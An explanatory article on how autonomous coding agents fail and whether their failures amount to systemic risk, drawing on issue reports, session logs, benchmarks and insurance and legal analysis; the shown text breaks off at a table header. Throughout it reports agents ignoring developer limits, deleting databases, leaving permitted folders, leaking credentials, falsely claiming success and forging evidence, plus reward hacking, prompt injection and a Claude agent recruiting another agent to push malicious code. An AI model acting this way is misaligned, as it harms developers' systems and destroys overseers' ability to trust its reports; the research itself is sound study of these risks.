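# Failure modes of autonomous coding agents, and whether they amount to systemic risk

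## Coding agents and how their failures are studied

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results over many steps, often with little supervision. Widely used examples are GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a bad line of code suggested by a chatbot, because the access that lets the agent test a program may also let it delete files or change a live service. Since 2025 researchers have been cataloguing these agents' failure modes, which are recurring kinds of failure defined so that different people can recognise them in a record of an agent's work. Researchers disagree about what the catalogues show, and above all about whether they point to a systemic risk, meaning harm to many users or services at once.

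### Model, harness and loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The harness, which some papers call a "scaffold", is the software that connects the model to the computer. It supplies tools such as file search, an editor and a terminal, along with standing instructions, a memory of earlier work and rules on which actions need a person's permission. Harnesses differ a good deal. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the same seven models in three of them: the lightweight MiniSWE, the OpenHands platform with its broad set of tools, and Terminus2, which works through an ordinary terminal. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) points out that evaluators commonly treat agents as models, although users deploy them as whole systems.

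The model and the harness work in a loop. The model produces some reasoning and requests an action, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and the model makes its next request, until it gives a final answer. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, call everything between a developer's prompt and that answer a turn. A session is a continuous stretch of work between a developer and an agent, usually several turns long, and a trajectory is the step-by-step record of what an agent wrote and did in one run. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history each time. In the GitHub Copilot data that Liu and colleagues analysed, a typical call had about 68,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of input and about 250 of output, not counting the model's reasoning.

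In a hypothetical task, a developer tells a coding agent that the date filter on a shop's orders page drops the last day of the range, and that it must leave the database alone. The request does not specify whose time zone determines when a day ends, so an error can arise before any work starts. The model first requests a search for the filter, which returns one file for the orders page and another for a monthly export. If the model picks the export file, every later step will be based on a wrong diagnosis.

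Suppose it picks the right file. The code there keeps orders placed before the end date, but the software treats "30 June" as midnight at the start of that day, so it leaves out every order from 30 June. The model changes "before" to "before or at", which looks right but adds only the orders placed exactly at midnight. The agent then writes a test using an order dated 30 June with no time of day. The software reads that date as midnight too, so the test repeats the edit's mistake and passes. Running the test can also do damage. If the project's settings point to the live database and the test program begins by emptying its tables, one routine command deletes customers' orders, against the developer's instruction. Finally, the agent reports that it has fixed and tested the filter. It did test the filter, but orders placed after midnight on 30 June are still missing.

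Zhao and colleagues distinguish an error, which is a faulty step, from a failure, which is the final outcome of a run. Had the agent tested an order placed at noon, the test would have failed and the model would have had a chance to repair its edit, which is the purpose of the loop. On long tasks, the harness condenses the history when it grows too large, an operation known as context compaction, and an instruction from the start of the session may be lost. Liu and colleagues found compaction in 7.8% of Copilot sessions, each time removing over 70% of the text sent to the model.

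Developers use these agents mainly in two settings: the code editor, or integrated development environment (IDE), and the command line, a text window for running programs. In the editor, the agent's changes appear in files the developer has open, and the developer tends to correct them as they come. On the command line, an agent can also publish a website or rewrite a project's history if the developer's account has that access. The setting does not determine how closely the agent is supervised. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes agents that write code alongside the developer in real time from agents that take an assignment and work on it alone. It puts Claude Code in the first group when it runs on the developer's own machine. An agent working alone typically hands back a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that a person reviews before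 they are added to the project.

### How widely developers use them, and how much runs unattended

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). In May to July 2026, 90% reported using coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily. Claude Code led with 39% of developers, followed by GitHub Copilot with 21%, Codex with 16% and Cursor with 12%. Reported daily use was lower in Stack Overflow's April survey, *Agents on a leash* (2026), at 40% of developers and 37% of all respondents, up from 14% in 2025. The two surveys had different respondents, questions and dates, so a reasonable estimate of daily use among developers by mid-2026 is between two fifths and two thirds.

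Public code shows how widely agents are used without relying on self-reports. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for traces of agents. These traces include configuration files and an agent's name on a commit (a saved set of changes). They found traces in about 72% of projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Among the new projects graded by intensity of use, 41% had agent traces on more than a fifth of their commits. The method misses agents that leave no trace, and it counts projects whose only trace is one configuration file. Many of the new projects are also themselves tools for AI agents.

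Most unattended stretches are short. Liu and colleagues analysed 13.5 million Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users from one week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds. The median session lasted about four minutes and included three prompts from the developer, but one session in ten ran for about three hours or more. The agent's own loop, rather than a developer's prompt, started 87% of the calls to the model. The pattern looks similar in Claude Code. Across the roughly 400,000 sessions covered in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. According to a model that read and classified the transcripts, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it.

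The longest turns matter more than typical ones for the question of harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median Claude Code turn at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Claude Code requires approval for every action by default. Newer users turn this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

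The tasks can also be large. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. A model made that estimate, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries. Anthropic's June study excludes non-interactive runs, in which no person takes part, though it describes them as a substantial share of activity. Its figures therefore provide little evidence about the agents people watch least.

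### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers study failures using four sources, each of which leaves something out. An important difference between them is whether they have a denominator, meaning a known number of sessions or runs among which the failures occurred, because a failure rate cannot be calculated without one.

| Evidence | Denominator | Who selects the cases | Real user present |
|---|---|---|---|
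| Public issue reports | None | Users who file a report, then researchers who filter them | Yes, but visible only through the report |
| Session logs | Sessions or turns | Developers who publish their logs, or the company behind the product | Yes |
| Benchmark trajectories | Runs of fixed tasks | Designers of the benchmark, then researchers who drop unusable runs | No |
| Live trials | Rarely a useful one | Testers looking for trouble | Yes, often in the role of attacker |

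Users of a piece of software post issue reports on public pages to describe faults and request changes. Most of these reports have nothing to do with dangerous behaviour. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) began with 16,586 issues and used three language models to cut them to 789, which people then read. The readers removed setup errors, feature requests framed as safety concerns, and bugs with no operational effect, leaving 547. Issue reports are good for finding rare and serious events, which a sample of a few thousand sessions could easily miss. They cannot show how common any failure is, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without a report, and developers have far more reason to report a lost database than a misnamed variable.

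Session logs record the developer's prompts, the agent's replies and traces of the tools it ran during ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from developers who had either saved their transcripts in public projects or agreed to public logging. These sessions can be used to estimate how often agents fail, but only among early adopters working in the open, and they include very little private company code. The study also counts a breakdown only where the developer objected to something in the conversation. It therefore misses errors that developers fix in the editor without comment, and it misses small coding mistakes more often than ignored instructions, which people tend to complain about.

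Companies hold much larger logs, but these lack different information. The Copilot records contain timings, tool names and whether each call succeeded, but no prompts or code. An analyst can use them to compute how often a command failed, but not to find out whether the agent did what the developer wanted.

A benchmark reverses most of these conditions. Terminal-Bench, which Zhao and colleagues used, consists of 240 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment) and a set of tests. The tests check only the final state of the container, so a run can pass even if the agent did something reckless along the way. Researchers can give the same task to every combination of model and harness, which lets them separate the effects of the two more cleanly than any other source does. The drawback is that there is no developer to give a vague instruction, change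 course or object.

Zhao and colleagues also selected which runs to analyze. Of 5,040 possible runs, they excluded 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems, since an incomplete record cannot support their analysis. They then kept only the 89 tasks for which all 21 combinations had a run, which left 1,794 usable trajectories. This filtering makes the comparison between systems fair, but it also removes many of the breakdowns in surrounding software that a working developer would encounter.

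In a live trial, researchers observe agents in a real setting. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a laboratory gave agents email, memory and a shared chat server for two weeks and invited colleagues to try to break them. The approach comes from security testing, which aims to find weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for. One successful attack proves that a failure can happen, but such a trial cannot measure how often it would happen to a developer who was not trying to cause it.

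### How researchers build a taxonomy

Researchers derive a list of failure modes from individual failures through open coding, a method from the social sciences. "Coding" here means attaching labels to records, not programming. "Open" means that the researchers create the labels as they read the records, rather than starting with a fixed list.

Tang and colleagues used a common method to build their codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Two researchers separately labelled 100 randomly chosen records, compared their labels and agreed on a first version. A language model then applied it to all the records, and people inspected ten from each subcategory to decide which subcategories to split, merge or redefine. The researchers revised four subcategories in the second round and merged a very rare one into its neighbour in the third. They then found nothing more to change, and the model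 labelled all 16,118 episodes with the finished codebook.

Whether such labels mean anything depends partly on whether two people, working apart, give the same record the same label. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of records on which they match. It can flatter. Jarmak gives an example with 100 records that two graders mark as pass or fail. Both choose pass for 85 and fail for 5, and they split on the other 10, so they agree on 90%. But each grader chose pass 90% of the time, and two people doing that at random would agree on 82% of records (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

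kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Tang and colleagues chose percent agreement instead because kappa can be low when one category dominates, even if the annotators nearly always match. That objection is fair, but percent agreement can hide disagreement about the failures, which are the records that matter most in a study of failures. In Jarmak's example, at least one of the two graders marked 15 records as failures, but they agreed on only 5 of them.

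Agreement also depends on what annotators are judging. The two researchers on Tang and colleagues' team agreed on 92% of records when deciding whether the log showed a problem as resolved, but on only 65% when naming its cause. Zhao and colleagues report high kappas, between 0.78 and 0.94, but both of their annotators worked from the same draft written by a language model, which can make agreement more likely. Even perfect agreement would not prove a label correct, because both annotators could make the same mistake.

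The failure categories also depend on the material studied. A taxonomy drawn from conversations includes ignored instructions, because developers complain about them, while one drawn from benchmark runs sorts failures by the step at which the run went wrong and what triggered the failure. Percentages from the two taxonomies can't be compared directly, even where the categories have similar names.

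## Three views of what the failures show

A list of failure modes shows what can go wrong, but not how worried anyone should be. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow standard practice in risk management by defining a risk as a failure mode together with its likelihood and the harm it would do. People who agree about what happened in an accident can therefore still disagree about the risk. For example, Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported that Claude Code had destroyed an engineer's live website, including years of course data. One reader may see an agent with too much access, another a model whose training made it too eager to finish, and another a product that a great many developers depend on.

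### Incidental, systematic and systemic

Incidental and systematic failures differ in their cause. An incidental failure comes from a local fault, such as a wrong setting, that someone can repair without changing how coding agents are built or trained. A systematic failure comes from the agents' design or training, so cleaning up after one instance does not prevent the next. Systemic risk concerns how far harm reaches. It is the risk of harm to many users or services at once, either because they depend on something shared or because harm spreads from one to another.

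Constraint violations, in which an agent breaks an instruction or limit the developer stated, are probably systematic but not systemic. Tang and colleagues found them in 38% of the 16,118 breakdowns in their session logs, more than any other kind. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. One turned a small change to a single database column into a full migration. A failure that recurs across so many products and users suggests a common cause in design or training, though session logs are not enough to prove it. But each violation happened in one developer's session, and its effects mostly stayed there. The developer lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of all breakdowns, and the damage to a system was hard to reverse in just 11 cases.

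Conversely, an incidental failure can expose many developers at once. Suppose the maker of a popular harness ships an update with a wrong default that lets test commands reach live databases without asking. The failure is incidental because changing one line fixes it, without retraining a model. But until the fix arrives, every developer who installed the update is exposed. As a real example of a single fault with wide reach, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer records. They add that security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale, so these cases are evidence of shared exposure rather than mass harm.

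In finance, where the idea of systemic risk originated, the term has a stricter meaning. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, quote a much-cited definition that refers to breakdowns "in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The definition was modelled on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off failures elsewhere. Hacker and colleagues derive four marks of systemic risk from finance and other fields: large scale, collective harm beyond the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections that let harm cascade in ways that are hard to predict. If ten thousand developers each lose an afternoon to the same bug, many users have been harmed at once, but the software industry has not broken down. Evidence can therefore establish systemic risk in the looser sense while falling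 far short of establishing it in the stricter one.

### Ordinary engineering faults

On the engineering view, a coding agent is new, error-prone software that developers have connected to valuable systems without the usual precautions. An agent can delete a database only if its account has permission, and the loss is permanent only if there is no usable backup. Software teams faced both problems long before language models, because people also mistype commands or run them on the wrong machine. The usual remedies work whatever caused the mistake. Teams give each account only the access its task requires, run risky work in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), require approval for irreversible steps, and check that they can restore their backups.

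Many practitioners drew this lesson from the accidents of 2025 and 2026. After an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database, a contributor to INFORMS (2026), the operations research society, observed that engineers had begun to use "Replit" as shorthand for a set of requirements, beginning with "sandbox first". In *Remediation*, the engineer Jack Vanlightly focused on recovery, because the Replit agent had told its user that the data could not be restored, and the user then restored it. Another agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS, whose hosting service kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data. The training company SmarterX reports that the programmer Simon Willison thought the real lessons were about the infrastructure rather than the model.

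Affected companies have given similar explanations. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a single week of March 2026, and internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon answered that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. Amazon has an interest in this account because it sells AI tools, but the account may still be correct.

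The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more general version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They think remaining in control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Their sense of "normal" includes technologies that transform whole economies, as electricity did. The essay is about AI in general, so it supports the engineering view of coding agents only by extension.

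According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others have since proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose an agent completes 90% of a set of tasks. If it always fails on the same tenth, a team can keep those tasks for people. If it fails on a different tenth each time, the team has to check everything. Measuring this difference is a normal engineering response, but in proposing it the researchers concede that agents do not automatically become more dependable as they become more capable.

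The immaturity of the tools also supports the engineering view. *Agents of Chaos* describes scheduled tasks that often failed to start. An upgrade to the harness during the two-week trial fixed part of the problem, though the paper's researchers believe that some of the flaws go deeper.

The view is more convincing about destructive commands than about wrong work. A permission system can stop an agent from emptying a table, but it cannot detect that the date filter described earlier still leaves out most of the orders from 30 June, because the developer allowed the agent to edit the filter. Better backups also don't explain why an agent disobeys. SmarterX notes that the deletion in the PocketOS case broke both the company's own safety instructions and the published rules of Cursor, the coding tool the company was using.

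### Failures built into the agents

Some people think the failures are built into coding agents because training rewards work that looks finished, and because an agent's design gives the model no reliable way to tell whose instructions it should follow.

The argument about rewards concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. For code, the grader is often a set of automatic tests, which can reward only what they check. A grader that missed the same error as the test in the date-filter example would give the faulty edit full marks. An agent that ignored the instruction to leave the database alone might lose no points.

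A simple calculation shows how scoring can encourage false success reports. Suppose an agent has failed at a task. The grader gives 1 point for work it accepts and 0 for an honest admission of failure, and it catches 80% of faulty work. Presenting the work as finished then earns 0.2 points on average, which beats admitting failure. If the grader also subtracts a penalty p whenever it catches a false claim, the average becomes

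0.2 − 0.8p

which is below zero once p exceeds 0.25. Better grading can thus remove the incentive, but only for faults that the grader sometimes catches. If it never checks whether the agent obeyed a particular instruction, no penalty will make a difference.

Tang and colleagues suspect that something like this has happened to coding agents. They suggest, as one possibility, that current rewards may favour correct code and "completion-oriented responses", while respect for a developer's limits and honest reporting "remain harder to measure". They note that constraint violations and faulty code appeared in the same session only 0.71 times as often as expected by chance, as if the two were separate problems. At least part of that figure has a simpler explanation. Constraint violations are more common on the command line and faulty code is more common in editors, so pooling the two settings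 would by itself lower the figure. Session logs also cannot show how a company trained its model.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes the stronger hypothesis that training on outcomes is "the primary driver of reward-seeking". The reasoning is that working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well under almost any scoring rule, so more training of this kind should produce more of the behaviour. Earlier research fits the hypothesis. Models trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat the grader, and reasoning about graders became more common over one training run of OpenAI's o3. However, that run was aimed at capabilities, and released models also go through other training. The basic problem predates today's language models. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly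 specified reward led a game-playing agent to pursue reward at the expense of other measures of success.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued to a general audience that training a model on people's ratings of its answers gives it an incentive to score highly rather than to help (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). Christiano helped invent this training method, and Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Christiano cited a safety evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and set up a second agent to pose as a user and persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

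Both men mainly worry about losing control of much more capable systems. The ordinary failures of coding agents can neither establish nor rule out that risk. A cause in training also need not be permanent. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for the tricks models use to score well will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that any single current method would be enough to control a superintelligence.

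The argument about instructions starts from the fact that the harness sends the model the developer's request, file contents, command output and other people's messages as one sequence of tokens. A sentence in a downloaded file that reads like an order therefore reaches the model in the same form as an order from the developer. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* calls it "a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug".

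A harness can specify the agent's owner, but the model cannot verify who is speaking. In the trial, agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke "most urgently, recently, or coercively". The researchers say agents lack any dependable record of whom they serve and what they owe each person, and call this "not merely an engineering gap". They also found that agents that could install software and rewrite their own settings did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and a person should take over.

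This argument rests more on how agents are designed than on the trial, which involved six general-purpose assistants running on two models and one harness. The assistants also rejected several of the attacks. Engineers can verify a sender's identity before a message reaches the model and limit what any instruction can trigger. The researchers accept that better engineering would remove some of the failures, which they call contingent, but they consider others fundamental. They disagree with the engineering view largely over whether checks outside the model solve the problem or only limit its consequences.

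### Dependence on a few models

An agent that rarely fails can still be part of a serious risk if many others fail at the same moment. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and they study it closely because too many claims at once can ruin them. An insurer covering 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a serious loss from a coding agent in a given year, would expect 100 losses a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical year departs from the average) is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so enough money for 130 claims will almost always be sufficient. If every loss comes from one shared flaw, the long-run average is still 100 a year, but all 10,000 firms claim together in about one year out of 100 and none claim in the other years.

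Even weak dependence makes a large difference. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses, the standard deviation becomes

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 9,999ρ))

A correlation (ρ) of only 0.01 raises it from about 10 to about 100. Studies that measure failure rates one agent at a time do not estimate ρ, so they cannot settle whether the risk is systemic.

Trout and colleagues argue that the conditions for such dependence already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. A flaw in one provider's models could quickly reach the products built on them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found that the model flattered them and could reinforce delusions. Trout and colleagues distinguish three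 ways losses can accumulate.

| Source of accumulation | How losses come to coincide | Record so far, according to Trout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Many customers depend on one supplier or tool, and it fails | Some flaws reached every user of a product, but researchers found most vulnerabilities before attackers used them widely |
| Correlation | Separate deployments share a weakness, such as poisoned training data, or an outside trigger, such as a court ruling | Researchers have demonstrated attacks on weaknesses common to many models, without a major loss |
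| Interaction | Agents set off or reinforce one another's behaviour | Experiments and small public episodes, without a catastrophic loss |

Trout and colleagues use "systemic" only for interaction, while the looser sense given earlier covers all three rows. They also list reasons for reassurance: most companies that build applications keep a model from another provider ready as a substitute, each provider offers several model families that fail in different ways, and rapid patching leaves flaws less time to do damage.

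For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding some events, such as large outages at model providers, and by limiting coverage to tens of millions of dollars per policy. This suggests that they cannot yet price the risk with confidence, but it does not show that the risk is large. The lead author's company underwrites AI risks and would gain from a bigger market. The 80% figure also covers AI deployments in general. Among coding agents, Claude Code's 39% in the JetBrains survey is a considerable concentration on one product.

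A substitute model helps only if it fails on different inputs. Reid and colleagues use the term monoculture collapse for when agents built on the same or similar models share a weakness and fail together. Adding more such agents increases agreement but not safety. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the one that edited the date filter might make the same mistake about 30 June and approve the change. Models from different companies may share weaknesses too, because their designs, training text and training methods are similar. Reid and colleagues treat monoculture collapse as a possibility that an organisation should test for among its own agents, so their guide is not evidence of how often it happens across the economy.

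A shared exposure can also be hard for anyone to see. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a model's developer knows about its weaknesses but not how people will use it, while users may never learn of the weaknesses, partly because suppliers keep information confidential. The legal scholars conclude that AI autonomy "generates new systemic risks". Their analysis supports the narrower claim that knowledge and responsibility are scattered along the supply chain, which could let a common flaw go unnoticed for longer.

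### What the EU's AI Act counts as systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be a risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, pass from a model into the services that others build on it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

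The wording about propagation fits the argument from shared dependence well, but the link to advanced capabilities excludes a lot. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a danger counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A fault that old and new models share equally would not count, however many people it harmed. Hacker and colleagues also criticise the Act for overlooking risks that arise when many agents interact. The definition probably has another gap for coding agents, because a dangerous default in a popular harness is not a capability of any model. The imagined update that exposed live databases would therefore be unlikely to qualify, even if it reached every user.

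The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. A coding agent that broke into other people's systems might fall under loss of control or offensive hacking. Ordinary unreliability is not on the list, so a model's legal classification is a poor guide to whether its everyday coding failures put many users at risk.

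### Questions that divide the views

The engineering view and the built-in view give competing explanations of the same failures. Concern about shared dependence is compatible with either, because a flaw that many users share could come from a bad default or from training. The seven questions below help tell the views apart. Their supporters have not stated every answer, but the answers follow from their arguments.

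| Question | If the failures are ordinary faults | If the failures are built in | If shared dependence is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common and how serious are the failures? | Small errors are common, and serious losses are rare and follow careless access | The same kinds recur across products, users and settings | Averages matter less than whether losses cluster |
| Do the causes lie in the model or in the software around it? | Mostly in the harness, permissions and settings | Mostly in the model, so failures follow it from one harness to another | In either, as long as many users share the faulty part |
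| What happens among several people and agents? | Identity checks and separate permissions remove most problems | Agents go on confusing whose instructions count | Errors and planted instructions spread between agents |
| Do agents report their own failures truthfully? | False reports are bugs that better checks can catch | Errors lean towards claiming success, most of all where graders cannot check | False reports delay the discovery of a shared flaw |
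| Do newer models fail less? | Failures of all kinds decline as the tools mature | Code improves faster than obedience and honest reporting | Failures may decline while more users share those that remain |
| Do separate agents fail at the same time? | Little, beyond tasks that are hard for everyone | Yes, where companies train their models in similar ways | Yes, well above chance, and most of all on the same model |
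| Do review, permissions and backups contain the damage? | Yes, in nearly all serious cases | They stop destructive commands but miss wrong work that looks finished | They protect single users, but fail together if they rely on the same model or supplier |

Some findings would be strong evidence against one of the views. If agents with narrow permissions and separate backups still caused frequent serious losses, the engineering view would be hard to defend. If agents almost stopped ignoring instructions when developers kept the model and changed the harness, it would be hard to blame the model's training. If agents on the same model failed together no more often than agents on unrelated models, sharing a model would add little to the risk, although a shared cloud service or harness could still cause them all to fail at once.

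## How common and how serious the failures are

Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how serious coding agents' failures are. In one, researchers read public bug reports and rated about 60% of the confirmed failures as high or critical in severity. In the other, researchers analysed logs of everyday sessions and found that about 90% of failures did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust. The findings are compatible because developers report serious failures but put up with most minor ones.

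### Failures that developers report

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas) draws on issues from the public pages of 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. It leaves out six agent frameworks that were also considered, because most of their issues concerned interface bugs, local setup or connection errors rather than the models. The filtering described earlier left 547 confirmed incidents, about 3% of the 16,586 issues. It favoured precision, so it probably dropped some real failures that users had described poorly.

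Three people then labelled the incidents. After training on 100 issues, two of them almost always matched the lead author's labels on test sets of 30 and 39 issues, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. The taxonomy has 33 types of failure in seven groups: damage to systems, security and privacy, functional errors, trust and transparency, maintainability, behaviour against the developer's wishes, and legal problems.

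| Failure type | Incidents | Share of the 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | Changing configuration files after an instruction not to modify existing code |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Deleting 3,421 lines of working code |
| Bypassing access limits | 100 | 18.3% | Leaving the permitted folder and editing files elsewhere |
| Forgetting earlier context | 89 | 16.3% | Relying on an eight-day-old notes file instead of the current code |
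| Claiming work without evidence | 86 | 15.7% | Reporting that it had undone a change that was still there |
| Forging evidence | 53 | 9.7% | Inventing a project history after causing a crash |
| Unfounded assurance | 50 | 9.1% | Calling code ready for use despite 16 serious security flaws |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 8.0% | Sending credentials from a local file to an outside service's logs |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can have several labels. In September 2025, for example, a developer asked an agent to patch a live service only by adding new code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then reported that it had undone the change when it had not. It also added a library that did not work on the hosting service, and the resulting crash forced an emergency rollback.

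Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of 547 incidents (59.6%) as high or critical in severity, with 176 high and 150 critical. Their scale runs from 1 to 5 and was inspired by one that security engineers use for software vulnerabilities. A score of 1 (negligible) covers trivial style issues, and 2 (low) covers changes that make code harder to maintain. A 3 (medium) means silent damage, for example when an agent disables security checks to get past failing tests. A 4 (high) means severe harm that takes extensive manual work to repair, and a 5 (critical) means immediate and irreversible harm.

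In one of the critical incidents, a developer asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. The database alone would account for $2,250 of the bill.

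The top score covers a wide range of harm, from a wasted $2,400 to an eight-hour session that compromised 23 days of development work. The $2,400 loss doesn't fit "immediate" harm well, and many companies would hardly notice it. Some incidents were near misses. The agent that relied on the old notes file proposed deleting a working login system to rebuild it, but the report describes only what would have happened.

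In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, a smaller study of 30 episodes, Yan (2026) dealt with this problem by grading each action's potential harm separately from its actual harm. In one episode, Google's Gemini CLI deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a project) despite the developer's rules against it. Yan rated the potential harm as serious because any work saved only on that branch would have been lost permanently. The actual harm was local because the developer could restore the branch from a remote copy.

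Of the 547 incidents that users described to Hasan and Biswas, 411 involved systems that stopped working properly, 170 involved data loss, 101 involved a security breach, and only 48 involved a financial loss. These figures rest on the users' own accounts, which angry users may exaggerate, but many reports include logs or quote the agent's output.

More than 65% of the incidents happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up or configuring a system. Hasan and Biswas conclude that the danger grows with an agent's power to change things, but warn that their data cannot give a failure rate for any task. Developers may ask for more bug fixes than documentation. The severity of failures within each task is better evidence because it does not depend on how often developers assign that task, although it still depends on which failures they report. Of the bug-fixing failures, 65.1% scored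 4 or 5 for severity, as did 68.4% of the setup failures, compared with fewer than half of those in documentation and optimisation.

The readers also looked for contributing factors, again allowing several per incident. In 244 incidents, the agent put its main task ahead of a limit the developer had set. In 141, it treated sensitive material like any other file. One agent investigating an authorisation error searched the developer's computer for credentials and put them into a command that exposed them to an outside service. The readers found invented facts about the project in 136 incidents, badly configured tools in 134, shortcuts that hid an error without fixing it in 122, and a failure to retrieve relevant context in 105. In 15, a safety rule was triggered by mistake. One agent deleted a developer's filter against offensive usernames because the filter contained offensive words.

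These factors are interpretations. Issue reports rarely include a full record of the run, so a reader can often see that an agent ignored a limit but not why. Several reports quote an agent's apology as an explanation, but the apology is also generated text and may not describe what caused the error.

Hasan and Biswas also compared the incidents with earlier research. They screened 68,816 papers published from 2020 to 2025 in 22 leading conferences and journals, and found 185 that described failures of AI code generation. Only two dealt with constraint violations, and none dealt with destructive operations or bypassed access limits. Ten covered copyright violations and six covered invented software packages, though each problem appeared in just one incident. Much of this gap probably exists because earlier coding assistants suggested text and could not delete anything, and peer-reviewed research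 on a new kind of product takes time to appear.

### Failures in ordinary sessions

Tang and colleagues started from whole sessions, most of which nobody had reported as a problem. Developers had saved 14,789 of them in public projects between September 2024 and April 2026, using SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of command-line sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. Together, the sessions cover 1,639 projects.

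A language model read each session and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. A second pass rejected 46% of the 29,896 candidates, leaving 16,118. The most common reason for rejection was that the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the visible chat. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. On a separate sample of 30 sessions, annotators gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness, so the method seems to find most of the failures that developers complained about in the chat.

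| Kind of breakdown | Share of the 16,118 episodes | Example |
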